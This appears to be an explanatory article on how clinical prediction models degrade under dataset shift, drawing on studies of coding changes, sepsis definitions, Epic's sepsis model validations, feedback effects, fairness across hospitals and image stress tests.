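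In October 2015 the United States moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals and insurers use to code diagnoses. The tenth edition has about five times as many diagnosis codes. Official conversion tables exist, but 27% of diagnosis codes had only complicated matches and 3% had none, according to an analysis cited by Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*.

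Lee and colleagues used insurance claims from people with coronary artery disease to predict heart failure and stroke. They converted every old code to the new system and kept only its first three characters, which removes most of the detail the new system added. They then trained a neural network on patients assessed up to the end of 2013 and calculated its AUC for each later month. The AUC declined slowly at first, then fell rapidly between October and December 2015.

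The conversion could not undo a change in how people code. Several categories became about twice as common or more after the switch, including chronic ischaemic heart disease, which does not double in a population within months. The speed of the fall is a little odd, though, because a patient assessed in November 2015 had at most two months of ICD-10 codes. Everyone in the study had more than ten earlier visits, so most of the history was still in converted ICD-9. Perhaps the latest visits had the most influence on the network's predictions, or perhaps something else in the claims changed that autumn.

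Lee and colleagues found that older records remained useful for predicting heart failure a year ahead. A network trained on about three months of new records had an AUC of 0.58, while one trained on several years of old records, with importance weighting to match the new codes, had an AUC of 0.66. The weighting improved results only slightly over using the old records unweighted.

In their Boston analysis of the same transition, Fernández-Narro and colleagues divided 239,246 admissions into twelve yearly sets, trained a model on each year to predict death in hospital, and tested each model on all twelve years. Models failed on data from later years and also on data from earlier years. They generally did best when the training year and the test year fell on the same side of the coding change. The years formed two clusters, and clustering them by model performance gave nearly the same groups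 as clustering them by the data alone. The death rate stayed steady, so prevalence shift was not the cause.

The exact date of the break is uncertain because the public data give only a three-year period for each admission, and the estimated year can be off by one in either direction. The break appeared around 2014, before the real change. Fernández-Narro and colleagues warn that estimating the year may also have made the break look sharper than it was, but their main conclusions held when they used the three-year periods instead.

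The statistical test linking the two sets of clusters treats the twelve years as independent, but neighbouring years resemble each other, so any two gradual trends could appear to be linked. No ward could have used these models to predict a death in advance, because hospitals usually finalise an admission's diagnosis codes after the patient has left or died. The models still show how a coding change affects the data.

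### New assays and new definitions

A laboratory can change what a test result means without changing the test's name. Many hospitals have replaced their older tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, with high-sensitivity versions. These detect much lower concentrations, and laboratories usually report them in nanograms per litre instead of micrograms, so the same amount of troponin appears as a number 1,000 times larger. Checking the units will catch the change in scale, but not the fact that many patients whose result used to be "undetectable" now have a number. If a model predicts heart attacks, the outcome can shift as well, because doctors use troponin to diagnose them and a more sensitive test finds more.

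Grouping measurements by concept worked well when the record system changed, but it doesn't protect against a change in measurement method and may hide it. Nestor and colleagues combined glucose from finger-prick, serum and whole-blood tests into a single input. These tests don't agree exactly, so a ward that switched from one to another would shift the input slightly with no visible change in the data's structure.

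The diagnosis of some conditions depends on a committee's definition. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, has no single confirming test. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one commercial model against three definitions in current use. The model ran during 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts in 2024, and staff did not see its scores. The area under the precision–recall curve in the table averages the positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity. Unlike the AUC, it tends to be higher when the condition is more common.

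| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Research and model development | US hospital quality reporting | Public health surveillance |
| Visits with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Area under precision–recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

All three columns use the same patients and scores. If a hospital changed its definition from SEP-1 to the Adult Sepsis Event, the AUC would fall by 0.09, and an analyst might spend weeks looking for a fault in the model. Which definition gives the best result also depends on the measure. The model was trained on Sepsis-3 and has its best precision–recall result there, but its AUC is highest for SEP-1.

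The recorded outcome can also change while its definition stays the same. In Dutta and colleagues' version of Sepsis-3, onset is the time of a blood culture or an antibiotic, both of which doctors order when they suspect infection. If doctors began taking cultures earlier or from more patients, the recorded rate and timing of sepsis would change even if the illness did not.

### How much a model loses in a decade

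In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022), Guo, Pfohl and colleagues measured the combined effect of such changes. They used a newer version of the Boston database, with intensive care patients from 2008 to 2019 in four three-year groups. Four hours after admission to intensive care, their neural networks predicted death within a week, a further stay of more than three days, the start of mechanical ventilation within a day, and sepsis within a week.

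The team trained networks on patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on each later group. Performance fell most for sepsis prediction. On patients from 2017–2019, the original networks had an AUC 0.090 lower than networks trained on patients from that period (95% interval 0.080 to 0.101).

To show what this means on a ward, Guo and colleagues imagined 100 consecutive patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis. The model flags anyone with a predicted risk above 10%.

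| Training data | Test data | Sepsis cases missed (of 11) | False alarms (of 89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, plus adaptation | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

The first row shows the performance a hospital would expect from the original test, and the second shows what it would get years later without an update. The second row has one more missed case and seven more false alarms per 100 patients. Whether that is tolerable depends on how burdensome a false alarm is, which the AUC drop of 0.090 does not measure. Unexpectedly, networks retrained on 2008–2016 data miss fewer cases than those trained on the newest data, but raise more false alarms. Because the 10% threshold is fixed, some of the differences between rows may come from calibration rather than ranking.

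The fourth row belongs to a family of methods that Guo and colleagues had hoped would do better than ordinary retraining. Domain generalisation looks for patterns that hold in every training period, since these may also hold in the next. Domain adaptation adds new patients whose outcomes are still unknown, here up to 1,500 from 2017–2019, and adjusts the network so that its internal features are similar for old and new patients. Of the five algorithms the team tried, some did slightly better than ordinary retraining and some did worse, but no AUC differed by more than about 0.05. Applying the methods more strongly didn't help.

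This may be partly because these methods mostly work on the inputs. Making old and new patients look alike can correct covariate shift but not concept shift, which can be seen only in outcomes, and the unlabelled patients have none. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which matching distributions failed for this reason. Retraining on data up to 2016 did raise the AUC, by up to 0.049 depending on the task, but it remained up to 0.071 below that of networks trained on data from 2017–2019. A hospital could not have had those networks in time, because training them requires outcomes from the period in which they would be used.

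Predictions of death and ventilation worsened much less. Guo and colleagues did not investigate why. One possible explanation is that identifying a death doesn't depend on clinical judgment, while sepsis depends on doctors' suspicions and length of stay depends on discharge habits. (The share of long stays rose from 29.8% to 35.2% over the period.) But starting ventilation is also a clinical decision, and its prediction stayed fairly stable, so this cannot fully explain the difference.

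A model can also fail when its inputs change, even if the outcome stays the same. In Nestor and colleagues' experiment, performance fell most for predicting death. Guo and colleagues took intensive care records only from MetaVision, so they did not test their networks on a new record system.

The performance of both simple and complex models declines slowly over time. Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, compared established heart-risk formulas, random forests and a deep-learning model on the records of 1.1 million people in England. They trained on patients assessed up to 2000 and tested on the following decade. All the models got worse, but the deep-learning model still performed best.

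Their work also shows a limit on retraining. A model that predicts five-year risk can learn only from patients whose five years are over, so in 2005 the newest usable patients date from 2000. Updating the model can improve how it ranks patients, but the predicted risks may still be wrong if the disease has become rarer or more common since then. Nestor and colleagues cite a similar problem in hospitals, from a nine-year study of kidney-injury models that largely kept their ability to rank patients while their calibration got worse.

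### Do models predict illness or the doctor's suspicion?

If test orders are as informative about patients as Agniel and colleagues' results suggest, an early-warning system might do well mainly by repeating what the doctor already thinks. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) develop this concern into an argument about how hospitals should judge such systems.

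Training favours any input that reduces the average error, whatever its origin. Blood lactate is a test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The order captures a doctor's judgment in one yes-or-no input, which is much easier to fit than a slow change across several vital signs. Using it is not data leakage, the error of feeding a model information from the future, because the order is already in the record when the model runs. But hospitals install a sepsis alert to prompt suspicion, and one that depends on the lactate order will arrive after the doctor has begun to suspect sepsis. It would also be least useful where staff are slow to suspect sepsis and most need the alert.

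There is good evidence that care patterns alone can predict outcomes. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million admissions using only administrative data and charges from the first day, with no test results or vital signs. The AUC for predicting death in hospital was 0.89, close to published results from full records. Models could therefore use care patterns as a shortcut, but this study doesn't show that models with access to physiological data do so.

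A more direct test is to discard all predictions made after staff started to act. Yang and colleagues cite such a test of an early version of the Epic sepsis model, a widely used commercial alert. The model's AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also excluded predictions that followed the first sign of treatment planning, the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing.

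The results differ for the updated version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted predictions only up to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. According to Yang and colleagues, this lowered the AUC range from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

Dutta and colleagues, who also tested the updated version, found no drop for Sepsis-3 when they kept only predictions made before orders for cultures or antibiotics. When they kept only those made before the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but the area under the precision–recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. A model that had lost its most useful information should not improve on the second measure, so the restriction more likely changed which patients were in the analysis, leaving a group in which sepsis was more common. The fall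 in AUC is therefore weaker evidence for the shortcut argument than its size suggests.

Other figures from the same hospitals fit this explanation. About two-thirds of all visits were emergency department visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Such patients are easy to rank low, which raises the overall AUC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 even with every prediction included. The lower AUC before lactate orders may therefore be due more to case mix than to lost clues. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that a before-and-after difference does not measure how much clinical judgment contributed.

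On this evidence, the early Epic model seems to have depended heavily on clinicians' actions and its successor much less. The shortcut is a risk, but its size has to be tested in each model. Even a good result before the first order isn't conclusive, because clinicians can suspect a problem earlier. A worried nurse may check blood pressure more often an hour before anyone orders a test. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the analysis with several markers of recognition, such as the first written concern and the first treatment.

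The paper proposes a stricter standard for any claim that a model recognises deterioration before staff do. Reviewers who see only what was in the record at a given hour would first have to judge whether the patient's decline was already recognisable. The paper does not test this proposal.

Deleting test orders from a model's inputs does not remove all information about which tests doctors ordered, because the pattern of measurements survives in other forms. The model in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) fills in missing laboratory values before making its predictions, but its developers acknowledge that some of this information remains.

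Agniel and colleagues object to treating care patterns as noise, because these patterns reflect clinicians' judgment and contain real information about how patients are doing. A model that helps plan beds after the first day's tests may reasonably use them, but they stay informative only while clinicians keep the same habits.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and doctors order a lactate test for 24 of them and for 76 of the other 970. Patients with an order then have a 24% risk of sepsis. If the hospital adopts a protocol that tests everyone on arrival, the risk among patients with an order falls to the overall rate of 3%. A model trained before the protocol that relied on the order alone would still predict 24%, eight times the average risk, even though neither the patients nor the disease had changed.

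### When the model changes its own data

A model also causes shift when people act on its predictions. If a warning leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event, the correct warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of the flagged patients (40%) and 45 of the other 900 (5%) would deteriorate. Now suppose staff respond to every alert, and treatment halves the flagged patients' risk.

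| | Alerts hidden | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Events among 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Events among 900 other patients | 45 | 45 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 47% | 31% |

The alert has prevented 20 events, but both measures are worse. The model also appears badly calibrated, because it predicts a 40% risk for a group in which 20% deteriorate. An analyst who saw these results without knowing about the prevented events might recommend switching the alert off.

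Retraining can turn this misleading result into harm. A model fitted to the new records would predict a risk of 20% for the flagged group. If the hospital treats only patients above 25%, these patients no longer receive the extra treatment, and their risk returns to 40%. The next round of retraining would flag them again, so the hospital could alternate between giving and withholding the extra treatment. Recording the treatment and including it as an input helps, but only if some similar patients went untreated. Otherwise the data can't show what would have happened without the treatment.

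Feedback can also make a model look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to take a culture and start antibiotics, and under a definition like Sepsis-3, those actions help qualify the patient as a sepsis case. If the patient's organs were failing for another reason, a false alarm could be recorded as a correct prediction. The antibiotics may also raise the patient's next risk score if the model uses medication as an input. So once staff can see the alerts, a rise or fall in measured performance is hard to interpret.

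The size of this feedback effect depends on how often staff act on alerts, how well the treatment works and how much of the new training data comes from patients whose care the alerts influenced. Running a model silently, as in Dutta and colleagues' study, avoids the feedback because the scores cannot affect care, but for the same reason it cannot show whether the alerts help patients. After launch, a hospital could test whether they help by hiding them for a random share of patients and comparing outcomes, which is easiest to justify while the benefit is still in doubt.

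## When patients and disease patterns change

A hospital's patients can change even when its equipment and record-keeping stay the same. A model can also be moved to a hospital whose patients were always different. In either case, three things may affect the model's performance, often together.

The case mix may shift towards patients the model handles badly. For example, Finlayson and colleagues describe how a celebrity's diagnosis can prompt people with few or no symptoms to get tested. Prevalence may change, as it does for influenza every winter. The relation between signs and disease may also change. Once many people took statins, patients of a given age and blood pressure had a lower risk of heart attack than older data suggested, so risk formulas lost their calibration.

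### What old subgroup results can predict

Many evaluations report a model's performance separately for groups such as men and women or young and old. A hospital with a different case mix can average those results again using its own proportions, which is called reweighting. For sensitivity:

expected sensitivity = sum over groups of (group's share of the new hospital's sick patients) × (old sensitivity in that group)

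In a made-up example, a model catches 90% of cases in patients under 65 and 70% in older patients. It wrongly flags 10% of healthy younger patients and 20% of healthy older ones. The disease affects 5% of the younger group and 20% of the older group. At the old hospital, 800 of every 1,000 patients are under 65, compared with 400 at the new one.

| Per 1,000 patients | Old hospital | New age mix | New age mix, half the prevalence | New age mix, different signs |
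|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 80 | 140 | 70 | 140 |
| Cases flagged | 64 (80%) | 102 (73%) | 51 (73%) | 78 (56%) |
| False alarms | 108 | 134 | 147 | 134 |
| Positive predictive value | 37% | 43% | 26% | 37% |

Reweighting predicts the "new age mix" column exactly, because only the proportions of the age groups have changed. If the disease is also half as common in each age group, the old positive predictive values for the two groups (32% and 47%) no longer apply. Bayes' rule can correct them, but only if someone knows the new prevalence.

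In the last column, older patients at the new hospital often have the disease without the fever the model relies on, so the model detects only half of their cases. The old data could not reveal this, so the hospital would have to collect confirmed diagnoses from its own patients. The positive predictive value happens to return to 37%, so anyone watching only that figure would think nothing had changed.

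Reweighting has limits even when only the case mix differs, because it assumes that a group such as "over 65" contains the same kind of patient in both places. Worst-case subgroup calculations don't require choosing the groups in advance, but they also assume that the model's error rate for a given kind of patient is the same everywhere.

Reweighting each group's AUC doesn't give the overall AUC for a new mix of patients, because many of the pairs used to calculate the overall AUC contain patients from different groups. In the Massachusetts evaluation by Dutta and colleagues, the sepsis model's AUC was 0.95 among emergency patients whom triage nurses rated "less urgent" and 0.74 among those who needed immediate care. A hospital that mostly treats critically ill patients should expect an AUC well below the overall 0.89.

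The choice of groups can matter a great deal. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) collected evaluations of prediction tools from Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of hospital record software. One tool scores a patient's risk of dying within a year, and two studies of it used the same threshold of 45.

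| | Adults aged 65 or over | Patients with metastatic cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Died within a year | 2.7% | 23.2% |
| Sensitivity | 23% | 63% |
| Specificity | 98% | 70% |
| Positive predictive value | 22% | 38% |

A cancer clinic that took the sensitivity and specificity from the general study and corrected only for its own death rate would have expected a positive predictive value of about 78%, twice the true figure. The score flagged 30% of the cancer patients who survived but only 2% of the surviving older adults, presumably because people with metastatic cancer have signs of grave illness that raise the score whether or not they die that year. Separate results for cancer patients might have predicted this higher false positive rate, but reweighting by age would not have.

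### When prevalence differs within the training data

Differences in prevalence can also distort what a model learns, as apparently happened with Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network. Scores from their experiment with artificial training sets give some idea of how much this matters. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC on both hospitals combined | AUC in Indiana |
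|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The Indiana intervals overlap (0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network and 0.552 to 0.730 for the one trained at prevalences of 9.9% and 0.1%), so the evidence that the imbalance inflated the score at the training hospitals is much stronger than the evidence that it lowered the score at Indiana.

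Training on data from a single hospital does not remove the problem. Another network correctly classified all 6,254 portable X-rays in a Mount Sinai test set as coming from a ward or the emergency department. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

The gap in prevalence between the hospitals came partly from their patients and partly from how the X-rays were labelled. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana X-rays came from outpatients. Zech and colleagues' software also counted a Mount Sinai X-ray as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Correcting for prevalence alone would count these looser labels as extra disease.

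### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Epic's sepsis model shows how hard it is to separate these effects. Epic built the first version, a logistic regression that scores each patient from 0 to 100, with data from three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, for which Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model's AUC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. It did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

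Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid-response team willing to check many patients, that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one, and that hospitals have to tune the model before use. It added that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but raise the share of missed cases above 67%, and the AUC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold.

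Much of the drop from Epic's figures to 0.63 may come from how each side measured performance rather than from a new population. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. His team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies.

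The choice of which scores to count makes an even larger difference. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, compared with the 0.62 given earlier for scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria. This 0.25 difference, at the same hospital and with the same model, is larger than the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's. So although the Michigan validation is strong evidence that the model worked poorly there, it is weak evidence that a change of patients was the reason.

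### Why the model did worse at some hospitals

A comparison of nine hospitals in one network gives better evidence of a population effect, because the researchers evaluated the same version of the Epic sepsis model at all of them. The comparison covered more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, according to figures that Patel and colleagues obtained from the researchers. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses.

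The two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, about 12%, had the lowest AUCs (0.54 and 0.56). The hospital with the lowest rate, 4.0%, had an AUC of 0.72. Prevalence alone cannot change the AUC. As the researchers also suggest, the reason is probably that hospitals with a lot of sepsis have many other very sick patients, whose vital signs and blood tests resemble those of patients with sepsis. The pattern has exceptions. One hospital had a sepsis rate of 8.2% and an AUC of 0.70, while another had a rate of 6.5% and an AUC of 0.60.

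The signs of sepsis can differ even within a hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services at one institution. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables were statistically significantly associated with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Only lactate was significantly associated with sepsis in all nine services. Significance depends on the number of patients as well as the strength of an association, so these percentages may exaggerate the difference. Machine-learning models performed more consistently across the services than fixed-rule scores.

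### The start of COVID-19

The pandemic changed the mix of patients at many hospitals within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model at hospitals in four health systems. They used a threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

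| Weeks from first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients alerting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, but total alerts rose by 43%.

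Part of the rise came from having fewer patients. Hospitals cancelled planned operations, which removed many relatively healthy patients. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, and nothing else had changed, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have raised the share to 14%. The rest of the rise must have come from additional alerts. The timing fits this explanation, because most of the fall in patient numbers came in the first two weeks and most of the increase in alerts came later.

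The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so it cannot show how many of the extra alerts were false. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died, and alerts for many of them may have been correct. But Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short, and that many hospitals designed their sepsis alert response around bacterial infection. Michigan switched off its alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, after nurses reported getting too many.

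A model can rank patients with a new disease by risk as well as it ranks other patients. Patel and colleagues include a Michigan study of another Epic tool, the Deterioration Index, which predicts events such as an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Its AUC was 0.80 in 607 patients with COVID-19 and in 21,740 without it, although deterioration was about five times as common in the COVID-19 group. In a separate study of 500 COVID-19 patients, the AUC was only 0.63.

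### What local training changed

For the first version of the sepsis model, Patel and colleagues calculated a pooled AUC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70), well below Epic's range. Nine of the 11 pooled sets of results come from the hospital network described above, and the other two come from Michigan and cover overlapping periods. The average is therefore a poor guide to what any other hospital should expect. By contrast, Epic's Deterioration Index had a pooled AUC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 in Epic's own tests.

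In a statement to TechTarget for *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models and that the current sepsis model can adapt to local data. Version 2, released in 2022, replaces the logistic regression with a large set of decision trees. Epic recommends training it on at least 35,000 local encounters.

Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it on their own past patients. To compare the sites, they set the score cutoff at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

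| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 was clearly better than version 1, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. But at least 74% of flagged patients did not have sepsis, and the same threshold still performed differently across sites. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have detected fewer than 60% of its cases. The model did better where more sepsis began in the emergency department, perhaps because sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to recognise, though four sites are too few to test this.

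The Michigan result also leaves out 30% of the sepsis cases. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so patients who developed sepsis within that hour had no usable score beforehand.

How much of the improvement came from local training is unknown, because version 2 also has a different algorithm and addresses earlier criticisms of the model's design, and no site tested it without tuning. Epic's reply fairly describes its current product, but the older results still matter because more than 100 organisations still used version 1 as of August 2025, while 95 used version 2.

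Training or tuning a model on local data may not help a small clinic. The rheumatoid arthritis model in *Assessment of a Deep Learning Model Based on Electronic Health Record Data* (Norgeot, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2019) predicts whether the disease will be under control at the patient's next visit. Its AUC was 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. A model trained only on 125 patients from the safety-net hospital had an AUC of 0.62, and tuning the university model on those patients left its AUC at 0.74. The team suspects that 125 patients were too few. The intervals are wide (0.65 to 0.83 for the university model and 0.52 to 0.72 for the local one), so it is uncertain whether the university model is better than the local one.

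The two hospitals differed in their patients, treatment and records. About 51% of the university patients were white, compared with 12% at the safety-net hospital, and 63% had received biologic drugs, compared with 29%. The university patients also came in more often, with a median of 100 days between visits instead of 180. The model divides a patient's history into 120-day periods, so a patient who comes every 180 days will have gaps in the data. The hospitals also used different record software. The drop of 0.17 is therefore the combined effect of these differences, and the study cannot determine how much each contributed.

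### Does fairness carry over to a new hospital?

*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model that works equally well for women and men, or for Black and white patients, in one setting also does so elsewhere. The study used 3,456 networks trained on chest X-rays from Boston to detect three conditions or the absence of any finding. For each network, the team measured the fairness gap, which is the difference between two groups in how often the network missed disease.

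Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Several methods could shrink the gaps on Boston data with little loss of AUC. Some give more weight to under-represented groups, and others penalise a network if its internal features reveal a patient's group.

The team then tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness did not transfer as reliably. Of 16 combinations of diagnostic task and demographic attribute, five showed a negative correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere, and three showed only a weak positive one. For fluid around the lungs, fairness by age carried over almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98). For collapsed lung, networks that were fairer by sex and race in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere (a correlation of −0.50).

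A network trained at Stanford wrongly classified ill women and ill men there as healthy at rates only 0.1 percentage points apart. When it was tested in Boston, the error rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. Reweighting by sex could not have predicted this, because the gap depends on the error rate within each sex and not on how many women and men the hospital treats. The cause could be differences in patients, equipment or labels.

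Choosing the network with the smallest gap between groups where it was trained is therefore an unreliable way to get one that is fair at other hospitals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that networks whose features contained less information about age, sex and race were often fairer at new hospitals. For the "no finding" task, they also found that networks with smaller gaps in error rates had larger differences in calibration between groups, so the same predicted risk was less likely to correspond to the same actual risk in each group.

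The recent sepsis evaluations are more reassuring. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no major differences in version 2's performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that tracked each group's sepsis rate. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the AUC was 0.92 for Black patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.88 for white patients. But all of these hospitals had trained or tuned the model on their own patients, so the results do not show whether it would perform as evenly across groups at a hospital that used it without local training. Even when AUCs are similar, a single alert threshold may miss more cases in one group than in another.

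## Changing images in controlled steps

An image stress test changes one property of the images at a time, whereas comparisons between hospitals mix differences in patients, scanners and labels. The tester takes scans with known diagnoses, alters the chosen property by a measured amount, and runs the same model on them again. Each patient serves as their own comparison, as in the experiment with ink marks around moles.

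1. Choose a change that leaves the diagnosis valid. Darkening a chest X-ray does not alter whether the patient has pneumonia, but mirroring it puts the heart on the wrong side, which is a finding in its own right. If the model draws outlines, the reference outline must still fit the altered image.
2. Set a ladder of severities that starts at no change and ends beyond anything the hospital expects to meet.
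3. Keep the patients, the model version and the decision threshold fixed. A tester who picked a new threshold at each step would miss the kind of failure that followed the Scottish software upgrade.
4. Run the model at every step and plot each metric against severity, with sensitivity and specificity as separate lines.

Counting the patients whose result changes also helps, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* describes melanoma models tested on flipped, rotated, brightened and otherwise altered photographs. One model's predicted risks changed by a median of only 0.014, but in one test set, 16 of 101 lesions got inconsistent results at a threshold set to match dermatologists' sensitivity.

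### Editing the finished picture

The easiest changes need only the image file. A brightness change multiplies every pixel value by the same number, and a contrast change moves each value towards or away from the image's average grey. Gamma correction raises each value to a power. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a gamma of 0.5 turns 0.25 into 0.5 but 0.81 into only 0.9, so it lightens shadows more than highlights. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and sharpening increases the differences between neighbouring pixels.

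Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, applied each of these five changes at six severities. They tested four network designs on chest X-rays from two public collections and on skin-lesion images from five sites. Two designs were convolutional networks, which combine small local patterns into larger ones, and two were transformers, which relate patches across the whole image.

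In most cases the AUC hardly changed, but the true positive rate (sensitivity) and the false positive rate (one minus specificity) shifted at the same threshold, sometimes together. This resembles the Scottish mammography case, where the AUC was high despite a jump in the recall rate.

The transformers' rates were steadier than those of the convolutional networks. But the Vision Transformer became much less robust when the team trained it from scratch instead of pretraining it on everyday photographs, so the advantage may come largely from pretraining. The size of the shifts also depended on the diagnosis and sometimes on the patient group, and the chest X-ray tests showed a disparity for Black patients. Islam and colleagues mostly present results for one step in each direction, because performance changed steadily as severity rose. Those results are enough to compare networks, but finding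 a failure threshold requires results at every severity level.

Simple edits can also reveal weaknesses in a model that has passed an external test. Doctors estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand and compare it with the child's real age to detect growth disorders. The company 16Bit built the model that won a 2017 bone-age competition run by the Radiological Society of North America. *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)* (Santomartino, Putman and colleagues, 2025) summarises a stress test of this model.

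The test used 1,425 X-rays from the competition and 1,202 from a collection new to the model, according to AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022). On unaltered images, the model's error did not differ significantly between the two sets. Rotations, flips, inverted pixels and changes in brightness, contrast or resolution all increased the error, but adding a standard left-or-right marker did not. Turning the X-rays upside down raised the average error from 6.9 to 45.2 months and lowered the average predicted age from 135.2 to 97.8 months. A child with normal bone development could therefore appear to be about three years behind.

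The team also counted clinically significant errors, those that changed whether a child's development was classed as normal, delayed or advanced. The cut-off was two standard deviations from the norm for the child's real age. This count is easier to act on than an average error in months, because a six-month error may matter for one child but not another.

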